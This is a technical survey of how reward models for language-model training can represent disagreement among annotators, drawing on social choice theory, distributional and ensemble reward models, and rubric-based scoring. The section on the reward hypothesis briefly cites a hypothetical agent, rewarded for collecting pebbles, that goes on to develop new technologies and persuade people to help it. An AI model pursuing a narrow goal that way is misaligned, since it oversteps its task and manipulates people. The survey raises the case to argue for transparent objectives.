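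In the loan example, suppose two functions are enough, one for candour and one for comfort. The frank reply scores (8, 3), its improved version (9, 4) and the comforting reply (3, 8). The improved version beats the original on both scores, but neither frank reply beats the comforting one on both. A balanced reply scores (6, 6). The annotator can't rank it against the original frank reply or the comforting one, but she prefers it to a coin toss between them, which averages (5.5, 5.5). Incomplete preferences can therefore still guide a choice between policies.

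The theorem gives a theoretical basis for assigning a response a list of scores. This basis is limited, because the functions need not correspond to criteria that anyone could name, and four or more outcomes may require infinitely many functions. The theorem also doesn't specify how to weight the functions against each other. If it did, a single weighted score would rank the pairs that the person cannot.

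*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a training method. Annotators can prefer either option, call them equivalent, or call them incomparable. Developers normally discard that last answer. The model gives each option several utilities. A clear preference is more likely when one option has a large total advantage, and "incomparable" is more likely when some utilities favor one option and some favor the other.

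They prove that no model of this kind can have a convex penalty if it behaves sensibly in extreme cases. Roughly, "incomparable" should be likely when the first option is far ahead on candour and far behind on comfort, or the reverse. Halfway between those cases, the options are equal on both, so "equivalent" should be the likeliest answer. But a convex function's penalty for a label at the midpoint can't exceed the average of its penalties at the two ends, so "incomparable" would have to be likely at the midpoint too. Without convexity, training can get stuck on a suboptimal solution, which does not happen when fitting unrestricted Bradley–Terry scores. Developers must also specify the number of objectives in advance, and an annotator may answer "incomparable" only because the question was unclear.

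### Combining people's scales

Even if every annotator had a complete ranking, combining them would raise a separate problem. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can meet all of the following conditions:

- It turns every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive collective ranking.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
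- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Majority voting fails the first condition because it can produce a Condorcet cycle. Borda's rule fails the third condition. In the earlier loan example, B came first with a Borda score of 0.7, although 60% of annotators preferred A. If the other 40% changed their ranking from B, C, A to B, A, C, A's score would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 and A would win, even though no annotator had changed their preference between A and B.

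Arrow's rules use only rankings, which don't show how strongly people feel. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when the rule uses each person's utilities, if those utilities can't be compared between people. Multiplying one person's utilities by a thousand would then leave their meaning unchanged, so it couldn't be allowed to change the result. A rule can maximise total utility if differences in utility are comparable between people, or favour whoever is worst off if levels of utility are comparable.

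John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 seems to offer a way to a single scale. It assumes that every individual's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, that the collective preferences do too, and that the collective follows any preference that everyone shares. The collective utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

If two gambles give everyone the same expected utility, the collective must be indifferent between them. Collective utility therefore depends only on individual expected utilities. Mixing two gambles averages both the individual utilities and the collective utility, so collective utility must be a linear function of the individual utilities.

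The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that an impartial person would imagine having an equal chance of being anyone. But equal weights are meaningful only if everyone's utilities are measured in a common unit. Suppose one annotator gives the frank, balanced and comforting replies utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, and another gives them 0, 0.6 and 1. The balanced reply has the highest total, 1.2. Multiplying the first annotator's utilities by ten leaves all her preferences unchanged, including those between gambles, but the frank reply now has the highest total, 10, compared with 6.6 for the balanced reply.

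Sen in the 1970s and John Weymark in 1991 objected, more fundamentally, that these utilities may not measure welfare at all. They represent choices between gambles, and those choices also reflect attitudes to risk. Suppose each person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected square root of their welfare. Harsanyi's formula would then add up square roots, so it would rank giving two people 4.5 units of welfare each above giving one person 9 and the other 1, although the second option has more total welfare. The result is still a weighted sum of utilities, but it isn't utilitarian in the usual sense. Harsanyi's defenders reply that without gambles, it is unclear what it would mean for one benefit to be twice as large as another.

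The collective conditions are also open to dispute. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a society that is indifferent about which of two people gets something they can't share might still reasonably prefer to toss a coin. Independence rules out that preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a person with incomplete preferences has no single utility function to include in the theorem's sum.

A developer who trains one policy for everyone still has to decide how often it gives each response. Since a policy can mix responses in any proportion, one that isn't Pareto-dominated maximises some weighted sum of people's expected utilities. If people have such utilities, the developer could justify the weights by, say, rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and counting everyone equally. But no amount of preference data can show that two people gain the same amount in going from 0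 to 1. A single scale of this kind can be defended as a decision about whose gains count and by how much, which needs an ethical argument as well as evidence about what people prefer.

### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning researchers have had a version of this argument about machines. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, put forward in 2004, holds that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes a different claim, that maximising reward in a rich enough environment can produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for example, must learn to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals. The paper also asserts that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives.

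Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, agreed that a single reward could give rise to some abilities, such as imitation, but denied that it was a general account of goals. They pointed out that a fixed weighted sum can miss some of the best available compromises, and that a scalar cannot represent strict priorities. The point about priorities holds for continuous scales and for gambles, but not for ranking a finite set of responses.

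Vamplew and colleagues' biological argument is weaker. Animals have separate drives, and pain requires an immediate response while hunger can wait. They argue that even if the brain puts these drives on a common scale, their relative weights change with circumstances. But a scalar reward can include such changes if it depends on the animal's condition, for instance by giving food a higher value when the animal is hungry.

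The safety argument for separate objectives holds regardless of what one number can express. Silver and colleagues imagined an agent, rewarded for each round pebble it collects, that goes on to develop new technologies and persuade people to help. Vamplew and colleagues saw a danger in such single-minded pursuit and recommended keeping objectives separate so that people can inspect the trade-offs, change them after deployment and find out what went wrong. These are good reasons to keep separate scores for as long as possible, even if the final choice requires combining them.

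Bowling and colleagues replaced the general question with a precise one by working out which goals a reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over sequences of events, called histories, and over gambles between them. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions are enough to define a reward, because each event's reward can be the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened. For it to depend only on the latest event, a fifth condition must hold: putting the same event t at the start of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1. Utility then satisfies

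u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

where h is the rest of the history and r(t) is the reward for t. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) had found a related result, that rewards can simply be added up only if preferences satisfy an extra additivity condition. The fifth condition does no work when a language model gives one response and receives one reward, so in that setting the dispute comes down to the original four.

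Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a limit can violate those four conditions. For example, a developer might want the most helpful policy whose average safety is at least zero.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 3 | −1 |
| Z | 0 | 1 |

The developer prefers X to Y because Y breaks the limit. But an even mixture of Y and Z averages 1.5 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so it meets the limit and beats an even mixture of X and Z, which averages 0.5 for both. Mixing Z equally into both options has reversed the preference, which violates independence, so no scalar reward can represent this goal through its average.

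Bowling and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is true of goals that meet their conditions and false of others. They note that vector rewards can express more goals, but only by breaking at least one condition. Someone who accepts incomparable values won't see breaking completeness as a drawback. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that designers who represent a goal by a reward rule out incomparable and incommensurable values before training begins.

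### Whether to aggregate preferences at all

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the use of a single number, and they also argue that preferences are the wrong thing to aggregate, because people construct them from reasons and values that a comparison doesn't record. Suppose two annotators both prefer a reply that advises a user against lending money to their father, one to protect the user's savings and the other because they believe debts damage families. If the father asked for a gift instead, the annotators might disagree, and no one could predict that from their earlier votes.

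Preferences can also be about different things, such as what people would enjoy or what a model should do. Most people might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but adding up those answers would measure immediate enjoyment, not whether the model should write them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto. They propose that the people affected negotiate standards suited to each AI system's role, and that the system be trained to meet them. Annotators' judgements would then be evidence about those standards. On this view, a scalar reward is still acceptable for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people are usually willing to weigh cost against comfort.

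*Position* (2026), a paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment, goes further and rejects aggregated preferences as a target. It argues that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. It proposes holding AI systems to a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty and competence, which it says people want on reflection. But that is also a claim about what people prefer, and they may not all want the same things after reflection.

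The best answer to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues comes from a point Halpern and colleagues make about Constitutional AI, which trains a model using written principles. Someone has to combine people's views to choose the principles and use discretion when the principles conflict. The same is true of standards for a role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant should help users with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best. In the loan example, this standard favours the reply that lists questions to ask. Annotators who want a direct answer would dispute the standard, and those who accept it may still disagree about how frank the questions should be.

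Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on principles more easily than on a ranking of every outcome. Where people can't agree, they suggest using separate systems or working out what people would agree to. Bargaining theory supports part of this, because its standard solutions don't need a common unit of utility. They measure each person's gain relative to what that person would get without a deal, and multiplying one person's utilities by ten doesn't change the result. The result does depend on what each person would get without a deal, and people who dispute the principles may dispute that too. Asking annotators which response a good assistant would give, and why, would produce better evidence than asking which one they like, but a developer would still need a rule for combining their answers.

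## Reward models that output a distribution or an ensemble

A reward model can represent disagreement about a response by giving it a range of rewards instead of a single one. This is the smallest change to the pipeline because it only requires a different last layer in the network. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this approach distributional preference learning and tried two versions of it on Meta's Llama-2-7B.

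In the mean-and-variance version, the last layer outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The model represents the rewards that different people would give the response as a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. In the categorical version, ten outputs give the probabilities of ten evenly spaced rewards from 0 to 1. These probabilities can form two peaks, one for people who love the response and one for people who hate it, whereas a normal distribution has only one peak.

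For a comparison in which an annotator chose y⁺ over y⁻, the mean-and-variance version adds a penalty of

−log Φ((μ(y⁺) − μ(y⁻)) / √(σ(y⁺)² + σ(y⁻)²)),

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below t. The formula follows from drawing one reward for each response. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, its mean is the difference of the means, and its variance is the sum of the variances. Φ then gives the chance that y⁺ comes out ahead. If C's mean is 1 above B's and both have a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts that 76% of annotators prefer C. If C's standard deviation rises to 3, the prediction falls to 62%. An ordinary reward model could lower its prediction only by moving the two rewards closer together. The categorical version finds the same kind of probability by adding up every combination of the ten values, with ties counting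 half.

The spread is meant to describe hidden context, such as differences between annotators, and not a shortage of data, so it should remain even with unlimited comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise its size across a dataset with

r² = Var[μ] / (Var[μ] + E[σ²]),

where the variance and the average run over all the responses. This is the share of the variation in reward that the response itself explains, and hidden context accounts for the rest. In their simulation with responses numbered from 0 to 1, people disagreed only about responses from 0.8 upwards, and both versions learned wide distributions for those. The true utilities give an r² of about 0.34, because the disagreements about that top fifth are so large.

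### A test with two mixed criteria

In Anthropic's public dataset, crowdworkers judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the mixture without indicating which criterion applied. At first the type of prompt revealed the criterion, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. The conflict the models had to detect was therefore partly artificial.

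| r² | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Categorical | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions correctly gave the mixture the lowest r². But they gave different values for the same data, such as 0.89 and 0.63 for helpfulness, so r² is more useful for comparing datasets than as a literal percentage.

The researchers then made the reward more cautious by scoring each response by its 1% quantile, the reward that 99% of its distribution exceeds, instead of its mean. For a normal distribution this is μ − 2.33σ, so a wider spread lowers the score. They tested the models on 187 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe response. They separately measured how often each model picked the response that annotators had found more helpful.

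| Reward model | Trained on | Scored the unsafe response higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Mixture | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, by mean | Mixture | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, by 1% quantile | Mixture | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | Mixture | 32.1% | 66.2% |
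| Categorical, by 1% quantile | Mixture | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring by the low quantile cut the categorical model's rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing its helpfulness accuracy, which was already two points below the ordinary model's. Both distributional models did worse on safety than the ordinary model when scored by their means, so the benefit came entirely from the cautious scoring. With that scoring, the mean-and-variance model beat the ordinary model by only nine pairs out of 187.

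Caution helped here because the unsafe responses were often the more helpful ones, so the two criteria gave them different rewards. Scoring by a low quantile penalises any divisive response in the same way, including a religious answer that half the annotators love and half dislike.

### Why comparisons may not fix the spread

Many combinations of means and spreads predict the same votes. Fang, Han and colleagues point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) that adding a constant to every mean changes no prediction, and neither does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. Neither change would affect r². But annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so the constant could also differ from prompt to prompt. Moving the prompts' means further apart in this way would push r² towards 1 without changing how well the model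 fits the votes.

Evenly split votes are especially uninformative about spread, because the predicted share is 50% whenever two responses have equal means, whatever their spreads. Comparisons with a third response can help. Suppose two responses have a mean of 0, but one has a standard deviation of 3 and the other of 1. Against a third response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the first wins 26% of the vote and the second only 8%. However, some datasets, including HelpSteer2, have only two responses per prompt, so the network has to infer the spread from patterns across prompts.

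Fang and colleagues' solution is to add coarse quality labels, which they call anchors. Each label places a response below a low threshold τ₁, above a high threshold τ₂, or in between. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the response's chances of exceeding τ₁ and τ₂. Then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁.

With thresholds at 0 and 1, a response that exceeds the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it exceeds the lower one only 69% of the time, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

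This works if the labels come from the same people as the comparisons. In the experiments, an existing reward model or a DeepSeek language model scored each response, and the researchers turned the scores into labels by cutting their range at two points. A single AI judge's label can't show how much people differ over a response. The network still learns a spread because it can't predict the label perfectly from the text, but that spread partly measures how unpredictable the judge is.

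The anchors did improve accuracy. With a three-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref, the anchored versions picked the correct response on 78.4% to 82.1% of pairs in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The same model without anchors managed 73.2%, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model 71.7%. But neither of these used the AI judge's labels, so the gain could come from either the extra information or a better variance. On a benchmark of human preferences, the Bradley–Terry model scored 59.3% and one of the anchored versions scored 58.2%. After training on another dataset, HelpSteer3, the anchored versions led on the same human-preference benchmark by 0.5 to 2.1 points.

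Predicting disagreement is difficult even when several people have rated every item. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found that models predicted higher variance for items with more disagreement, but the predictions clustered in the middle and barely distinguished moderate from strong disagreement. Some models that predicted the whole distribution of ratings tracked human variance better than models trained to predict variance directly.

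*Diffusion Reward Models* also predicts a distribution, without assuming its shape. A small network starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a reward remains. Repeating this gives a sample of rewards for the same response, and the main tests used 32. Across five benchmarks, the method averaged 66.2, compared with 66.1 for URM, which predicts a mean and variance. QRM, which predicts a fixed set of quantiles, averaged 64.1, and ArmoRM, which combines several scores into one, averaged 62.3. Allowing any shape therefore brought almost no gain in accuracy over URM's normal distribution. Skywork-Reward-V2, an ordinary scalar model trained on carefully curated data, reached 76.9.

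The sampled rewards resembled human ratings more than a baseline that used the overall distribution of ratings for every response. On HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, which run from 0 to 4, the average distance between the sampled and human distributions was 0.80 points, compared with 1.03 for the baseline. For correctness, the diffusion model did better than the baseline on this measure but slightly worse on two others. Its samples formed separate clusters for 63% of the responses that had received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings were within a point of each other.

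Some of this spread does not come from disagreement between people. On a set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 50.8% to 57.0% when the 30% of decisions in which the top two candidates' rewards overlapped most were excluded. These answers are either right or wrong, so the overlap mostly reflects the model's uncertainty about which are correct.

### Which people hold which views

A separate reward distribution for each response shows how many people like it, but not whether the same people like another response. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, call this missing information "persistent annotator identity". Suppose two populations each contain two equal-sized groups that value responses A and B as follows.

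| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population, group 1 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| First population, group 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second population, group 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Second population, group 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

In both populations, half the people value A at 5 and half at 1, while half value B at 4 and half at 0, so the spreads are identical. But everyone in the first population prefers A, and the second is evenly split. If a system used both responses at different points in a conversation, the two groups in the second population would get the same total value, while one group in the first would get nine times as much as the other.

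The training penalty also ignores how each person's two rewards are related, because it draws the rewards independently, as if one person had judged A and someone else B. Given the correct spreads, it would wrongly predict that 75% of each population prefers A. Training would then distort the spreads to match the votes. In the first population, it would separate them until they barely overlapped, and nothing would show that group 2 likes neither response.

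How much this matters depends on what the spread is for. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues learn a set of reward functions or policies meant to include the best one for each group. They accept that a separate spread for each response is enough to judge the risk of that response. It does not show whether the same people lose every time.

### An ensemble whose votes match the annotators'

To keep a person's views together, developers can use several complete reward functions, each of which scores every response to every prompt. Developers already train such ensembles, but usually average their scores to stop a policy from exploiting one reward model's mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging solves this problem if the models' errors cancel out. If the models share a bias, the policy follows the biased average. Reward models fitted to the same pooled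 votes would all tend towards the same Borda ranking, so averaging them would not recover minority views.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead train the members of an ensemble to disagree as often as people do. Each reward function has a weight, and the weights add up to one. The ensemble's predicted share for y over z, written p̂(y, z), is the total weight of the functions that score y higher. If p(y, z) is the share of annotators who prefer y, the ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated when

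E[(p̂(y, z) − p(y, z))²] ≤ ε,

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of responses from the reference model. With three equally weighted functions that rank the loan responses ABC, BCA and CAB, the error is zero for the cycle of two-thirds majorities that no single reward can represent.

A small ensemble can be accurate. Suppose we pick k annotators at random and weight their reward functions equally. For a pair on which a share p of annotators prefers y, the expected squared error in the ensemble's estimate of p is p(1 − p)/k, at most 1/(4k). Some choice of annotators must do at least as well as this average, so 25 functions are enough for an average squared error of 0.01 across pairs, or about ten percentage points on a typical pair, however many annotators there are. This proves only that such an ensemble exists. Halpern and colleagues show that finding a perfectly calibrated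 one is NP-hard even for a single prompt with every vote share known, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP.

They also prove that an ensemble can drop its most extreme reward functions with a limited loss of calibration, but the bound is loose. On data as divided as HelpSteer2, with an error of 0.01, either no reward function counts as extreme or the theorem allows extreme ones to hold at least two-thirds of the weight.

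The practical method builds the ensemble one reward model at a time and doesn't require knowing who cast which vote. The first model learns from the vote shares. Each later model learns from the ensemble's remaining errors, and the researchers readjust all the weights after adding it. They trained eight models this way, starting from Llama-3-8B, on each of four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries, and PersonalLLM, where the votes come from ten reward models instead of people.

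The benchmark was the lowest error a single reward function could achieve if each of its preferences were read as a prediction that all annotators agree. Ensembles of two to four reward functions beat it on all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at around six. However, this benchmark is easy to beat where annotators are divided. An ensemble of a reward function and its exact reverse, equally weighted, predicts a 50% split for every pair, and its error is below the benchmark whenever the average majority is under 75%. The average majority was 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, so an ensemble that had learned nothing could beat the benchmark on both. The results are more convincing for PersonalLLM, where the average was 76%, and the Reddit summaries, where it was 84%. The benchmark fairly describes a strongly optimised policy, which nearly always gives the top-scoring response, but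 a Bradley–Terry model's predicted vote shares would have been a harder test.

The members ranked new responses differently. In one example, the researchers asked whether the Bible is based on facts and had five of the reward models each pick the best of 100 answers. All five picks were cautious and neutral, differing mainly in length and emphasis. The candidates all came from one language model, so the set may have included few answers with clearly different values.

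Even a perfectly calibrated ensemble may not match any real groups of people. If every pair of three responses splits 50–50, half the annotators might rank them ABC and half CBA, or half BAC and half CAB. An ensemble representing either population would fit the votes perfectly, but B is nobody's favourite in the first and half the annotators' favourite in the second. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise votes can't distinguish these cases and that annotators would have to rank larger sets of responses. The same problem arises across prompts. If annotators split evenly on a question about religion and on another about lending, the votes don't show whether the religious half is also the half that favours lending. Each ensemble member represents a consistent set of views, but it may be a combination that no actual person holds.

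### Choosing a response once the spread is known

Knowing the spread isn't enough to decide which response to give. Suppose everyone values response X at 3, while 80% of people value response Y at 5 and the other 20% value it at 0. Y has a higher mean than X (4 versus 3) but also a higher standard deviation (2 versus 0).

| | Mean | Mean − 0.4σ | 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Y | 4 | 3.2 | 0 |

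Y scores higher on the mean and on the mildly cautious rule in the middle column, which *Diffusion Reward Models* tested. Choosing the best of several responses by that rule instead of by the mean improved results by less than 0.4 percentage points in every test. X scores higher on the 1% quantile because that quantile doesn't reflect how much the satisfied majority gains. That may be right for a response that could seriously harm someone, but for matters of taste it gives a tiny minority a near-veto. Fang and colleagues found that lower quantiles selected better responses, but they used another scalar reward model to judge the responses, so the result doesn't show that people who disagree were better served.

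All three rules turn the distribution back into one number per response, which produces a single ranking. A system can avoid this by training a policy on each member of an ensemble and sampling one policy for each request, with probability proportional to the member's weight. In the example, it would give Y 80% of the time and X 20% of the time. If the choice doesn't depend on who is asking, 68% of people would get the response they prefer (0.8² + 0.2²), compared with 80% if the system always gave Y. The average value would also fall, from 4 to 3.8, but the minority would get its preferred response 20% of the time instead of never.

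To avoid leaving this to chance, Halpern and colleagues suggest either showing users several responses or matching the policy to their stated preference. They also accept that reflecting the population is the wrong aim for some sensitive subjects, where a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer. If 5% of annotators favoured a dangerous response, a perfectly calibrated ensemble would give that view 5% of the weight, and a developer who sampled from the ensemble would have to decide separately whether to exclude it.

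## Scoring several criteria separately

An ensemble fitted to pooled votes can match how often annotators disagree without showing what they disagree about. Developers can learn more by asking annotators to judge each response on several criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained on those judgements gives each response a vector reward, which is a list with one score per criterion.

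### Learning one score per criterion

Annotators can rate a response on each criterion, say from 1 to 5, or compare two responses one criterion at a time. Song describes a narrower format, with a yes-or-no label for whether a response meets one stated requirement, such as being correct or clear.

The network needs only a small change: its last layer takes a separate weighted sum of the features for each criterion. With ratings, training minimises the squared error

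Σₖ (rₖ(x, y) − sₖ)²,

where sₖ is the annotator's rating on criterion k and rₖ is the model's prediction. With comparisons, each criterion has its own Bradley–Terry penalty, and the preferred response can differ from one criterion to the next.

Ratings carry more information than comparisons. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, point out that a pair rated 1 and 5 looks the same as a pair rated 2 and 3 once a developer has converted both into comparisons. Minimising squared error also fits each score to the average rating instead of a Borda score, so the result doesn't depend on which other candidates the developer sampled. But averaging assumes that every annotator means the same thing by a 4, and it hides disagreement within a criterion. If half the annotators rate a response 5 for harmlessness and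 half rate it 1, the best prediction is 3, the same as if everyone had rated it 3.

When scores are combined, their units affect how much each criterion counts. If helpfulness runs from 1 to 5 and safety from 0 to 100, safety will dominate an equally weighted sum. The problem is less obvious with scores learned from comparisons, where a gap of 1.39 on a criterion means that 80% of judgements favour one response. The unit therefore reflects how consistently annotators judge the criterion, not how much it matters.

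One remedy is to standardise each score by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation over a reference set. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* when they built simulated users from ten concepts whose scales differed by a factor of five. Without the adjustment, users with apparently different weights could end up with almost the same reward. But if nearly every response in the reference set is safe, standardising will make a trivial difference in safety count as much as a large difference in helpfulness.

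### ArmoRM and weights that depend on the prompt

Wang and colleagues trained their reward model, ArmoRM, on ratings from eight datasets to score responses on 19 criteria, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They froze an existing Bradley–Terry reward model based on Llama-3-8B and fitted only a new final layer.

ArmoRM still needed a single number to rank responses. Wang and colleagues thought fixed weights too rigid, because safety should count heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a maths problem. They added a small network, the gating layer, which takes the features of the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to one. The final reward is

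R(x, y) = g(x) · r(x, y),

where g(x) is the list of weights. Suppose one response scores 5 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, and another scores 3 and 5. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the first wins by 4.7 to 3.2. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the second wins by 4.4 to 2.9. The team trained the gating layer on ordinary pairwise preferences from ten datasets, leaving the 19 scores fixed.

Most of those scores rose with the length of the response, and since the weights couldn't be negative, any mixture of them would have favoured long answers. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, choosing the multiple that removed the correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset. This can reorder responses. If the multiple is 0.5, a response with helpfulness 4 and verbosity 5 has its helpfulness cut to 1.5, below a response with helpfulness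 3 and verbosity 2, which is cut to 2. The correction suits the average prompt but can penalise a long answer when the prompt needs one.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it was built on and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. The gains came mainly from reasoning (86.4 to 97.3) and difficult chat comparisons (65.1 to 76.8). On ordinary chat, its score fell from 99.4 to 96.9. These figures don't isolate the effect of separate scores, because ArmoRM was also trained on ratings and comparisons that the older model may not have been trained on. An ordinary model trained on the same data would have been a fairer baseline. Better data has since mattered more than separate scores. In the five-benchmark comparison described earlier, the scalar Skywork-Reward-V2 finished well ahead of ArmoRM.

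The gating layer also limits how ArmoRM can handle disagreement between annotators. Its weights depend only on the prompt, so two people who ask the same question get the same weights and the same ranking of responses. A developer can see which criteria produced a score, but for any given prompt the model still assigns each response a single scalar reward, using weights fitted to pooled votes.

### Criteria written as rubrics

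Many reward systems from 2025 and 2026 write their criteria as a rubric and have a language model judge responses against it. A simple version scores each response on every item and adds up the weighted scores. Jia and colleagues object that this works only if the scores mean the same thing across prompts, criteria and separate calls to the judge. They add that a fixed rubric tends to describe one ideal answer, which open-ended requests often don't have.

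Their own system starts from a general guideline on how to write criteria, which ones to prioritise and which failures are never acceptable. For each pair of responses, the judge lists the important differences, writes weighted criteria to fit them, and gives a verdict from −2 to 2 on each one. The system then calculates the weighted average outside the judge. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 and verdicts of 1, −2 and 2, the average is (3 − 4 + 2)/6 ≈ 0.17, so the first response wins narrowly. Separate automatic checks, such as word limits or known correct answers, can add to the reward or veto a response.

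The judge writes new criteria and weights for each pair, so its preferences among three responses can form a cycle. Policy training doesn't reveal such cycles because it compares each response only with a single reference response from the same batch.

Someone still has to choose the criteria, as with the principles in Constitutional AI. Jia and colleagues refined their general guideline with an automated search that added, deleted and modified criteria, keeping the versions that agreed most often with human labels on about 2,000 pairs. Even where people would have split 60 to 40 on a pair, the search favoured wording that reproduced the one recorded verdict. Developers now pool preferences when they select the rubric. Song also notes that keeping criteria separate during training makes convergence slower and less stable.

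### Shared scores with different weights

To represent people who disagree, a vector reward needs weights that vary from person to person. The usual assumption is that annotator i's reward is

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ · r(x, y),

so that everyone shares the same scores and differs only in the weights wᵢ. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, state this formally, with far fewer scores than the language model has features. Their guarantees for learning the scores also need people's weights to vary in every direction. If nobody in the data cares about a criterion, no amount of data will reveal it.

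This example uses three of the loan responses: A (lend only what you can spare), B (refuse politely) and D (lend the whole sum). The criteria are protecting the user's savings and helping the father. The first annotator gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the second gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

| | Savings | Father | First annotator | Second annotator | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
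| A | 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

The first annotator ranks the responses B, A, D and the second ranks them D, A, B. They disagree on every pair, so a reward fitted to their pooled votes gives all three responses the same score. The vector reward predicts all six of their choices and identifies A as the best compromise under equal weights.

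It also predicts other people's rankings. Someone whose weight on savings is above two-thirds will put B first, someone below 0.4 will put D first, and anyone in between will put A first. Comparing A with B and A with D is enough to tell which range a new user falls in. It also predicts that nobody will rank A last unless they want the user to lose money and the father to go without help.

The assumption fails when people disagree about the scores themselves. Suppose two annotators care only about avoiding harm. One thinks lending everything is more harmful than refusing, and the other thinks refusing is worse because it damages the family. Both agree that a fifth response, E, which advises threatening the father, is the most harmful. From least to most harmful, the first annotator ranks the three responses B, D, E and the second ranks them D, B, E.

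No shared harmlessness score can produce both annotators' preferences. If the first annotator's weight is positive, B must score above D, and D above E. The second annotator would then need a negative weight to prefer D to B, but that would also make E their favourite. Giving the first annotator a negative weight leads to the same contradiction. A model trained on the two annotators' average ratings might well give B and D equal harmlessness scores, which would erase the disagreement.

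Splitting harm into harm to savings and harm to the family would solve this case. The formula can fit any group of people if the developer adds enough scores, because each annotator could have their own. The assumption is therefore meaningful only if a few scores are enough for many people across many prompts. Two people who mean the same thing by harm when the subject is money may mean different things when it is religion or drugs, and each difference may require another score. Drago and colleagues point out that finding the smallest number of scores that reproduces a partial ranking is NP-hard, even for a finite set of options.

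### Inferring a user's weights from a few comparisons

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, criticise methods that have a designer choose the criteria in advance. The alternative is to learn the scores and the weights together, from comparisons that record who made them. Recommender systems have long worked this way, predicting a person's taste from that of similar people. Once the scoring shared by all users is fixed, a new user only has to supply enough comparisons to estimate a few weights.

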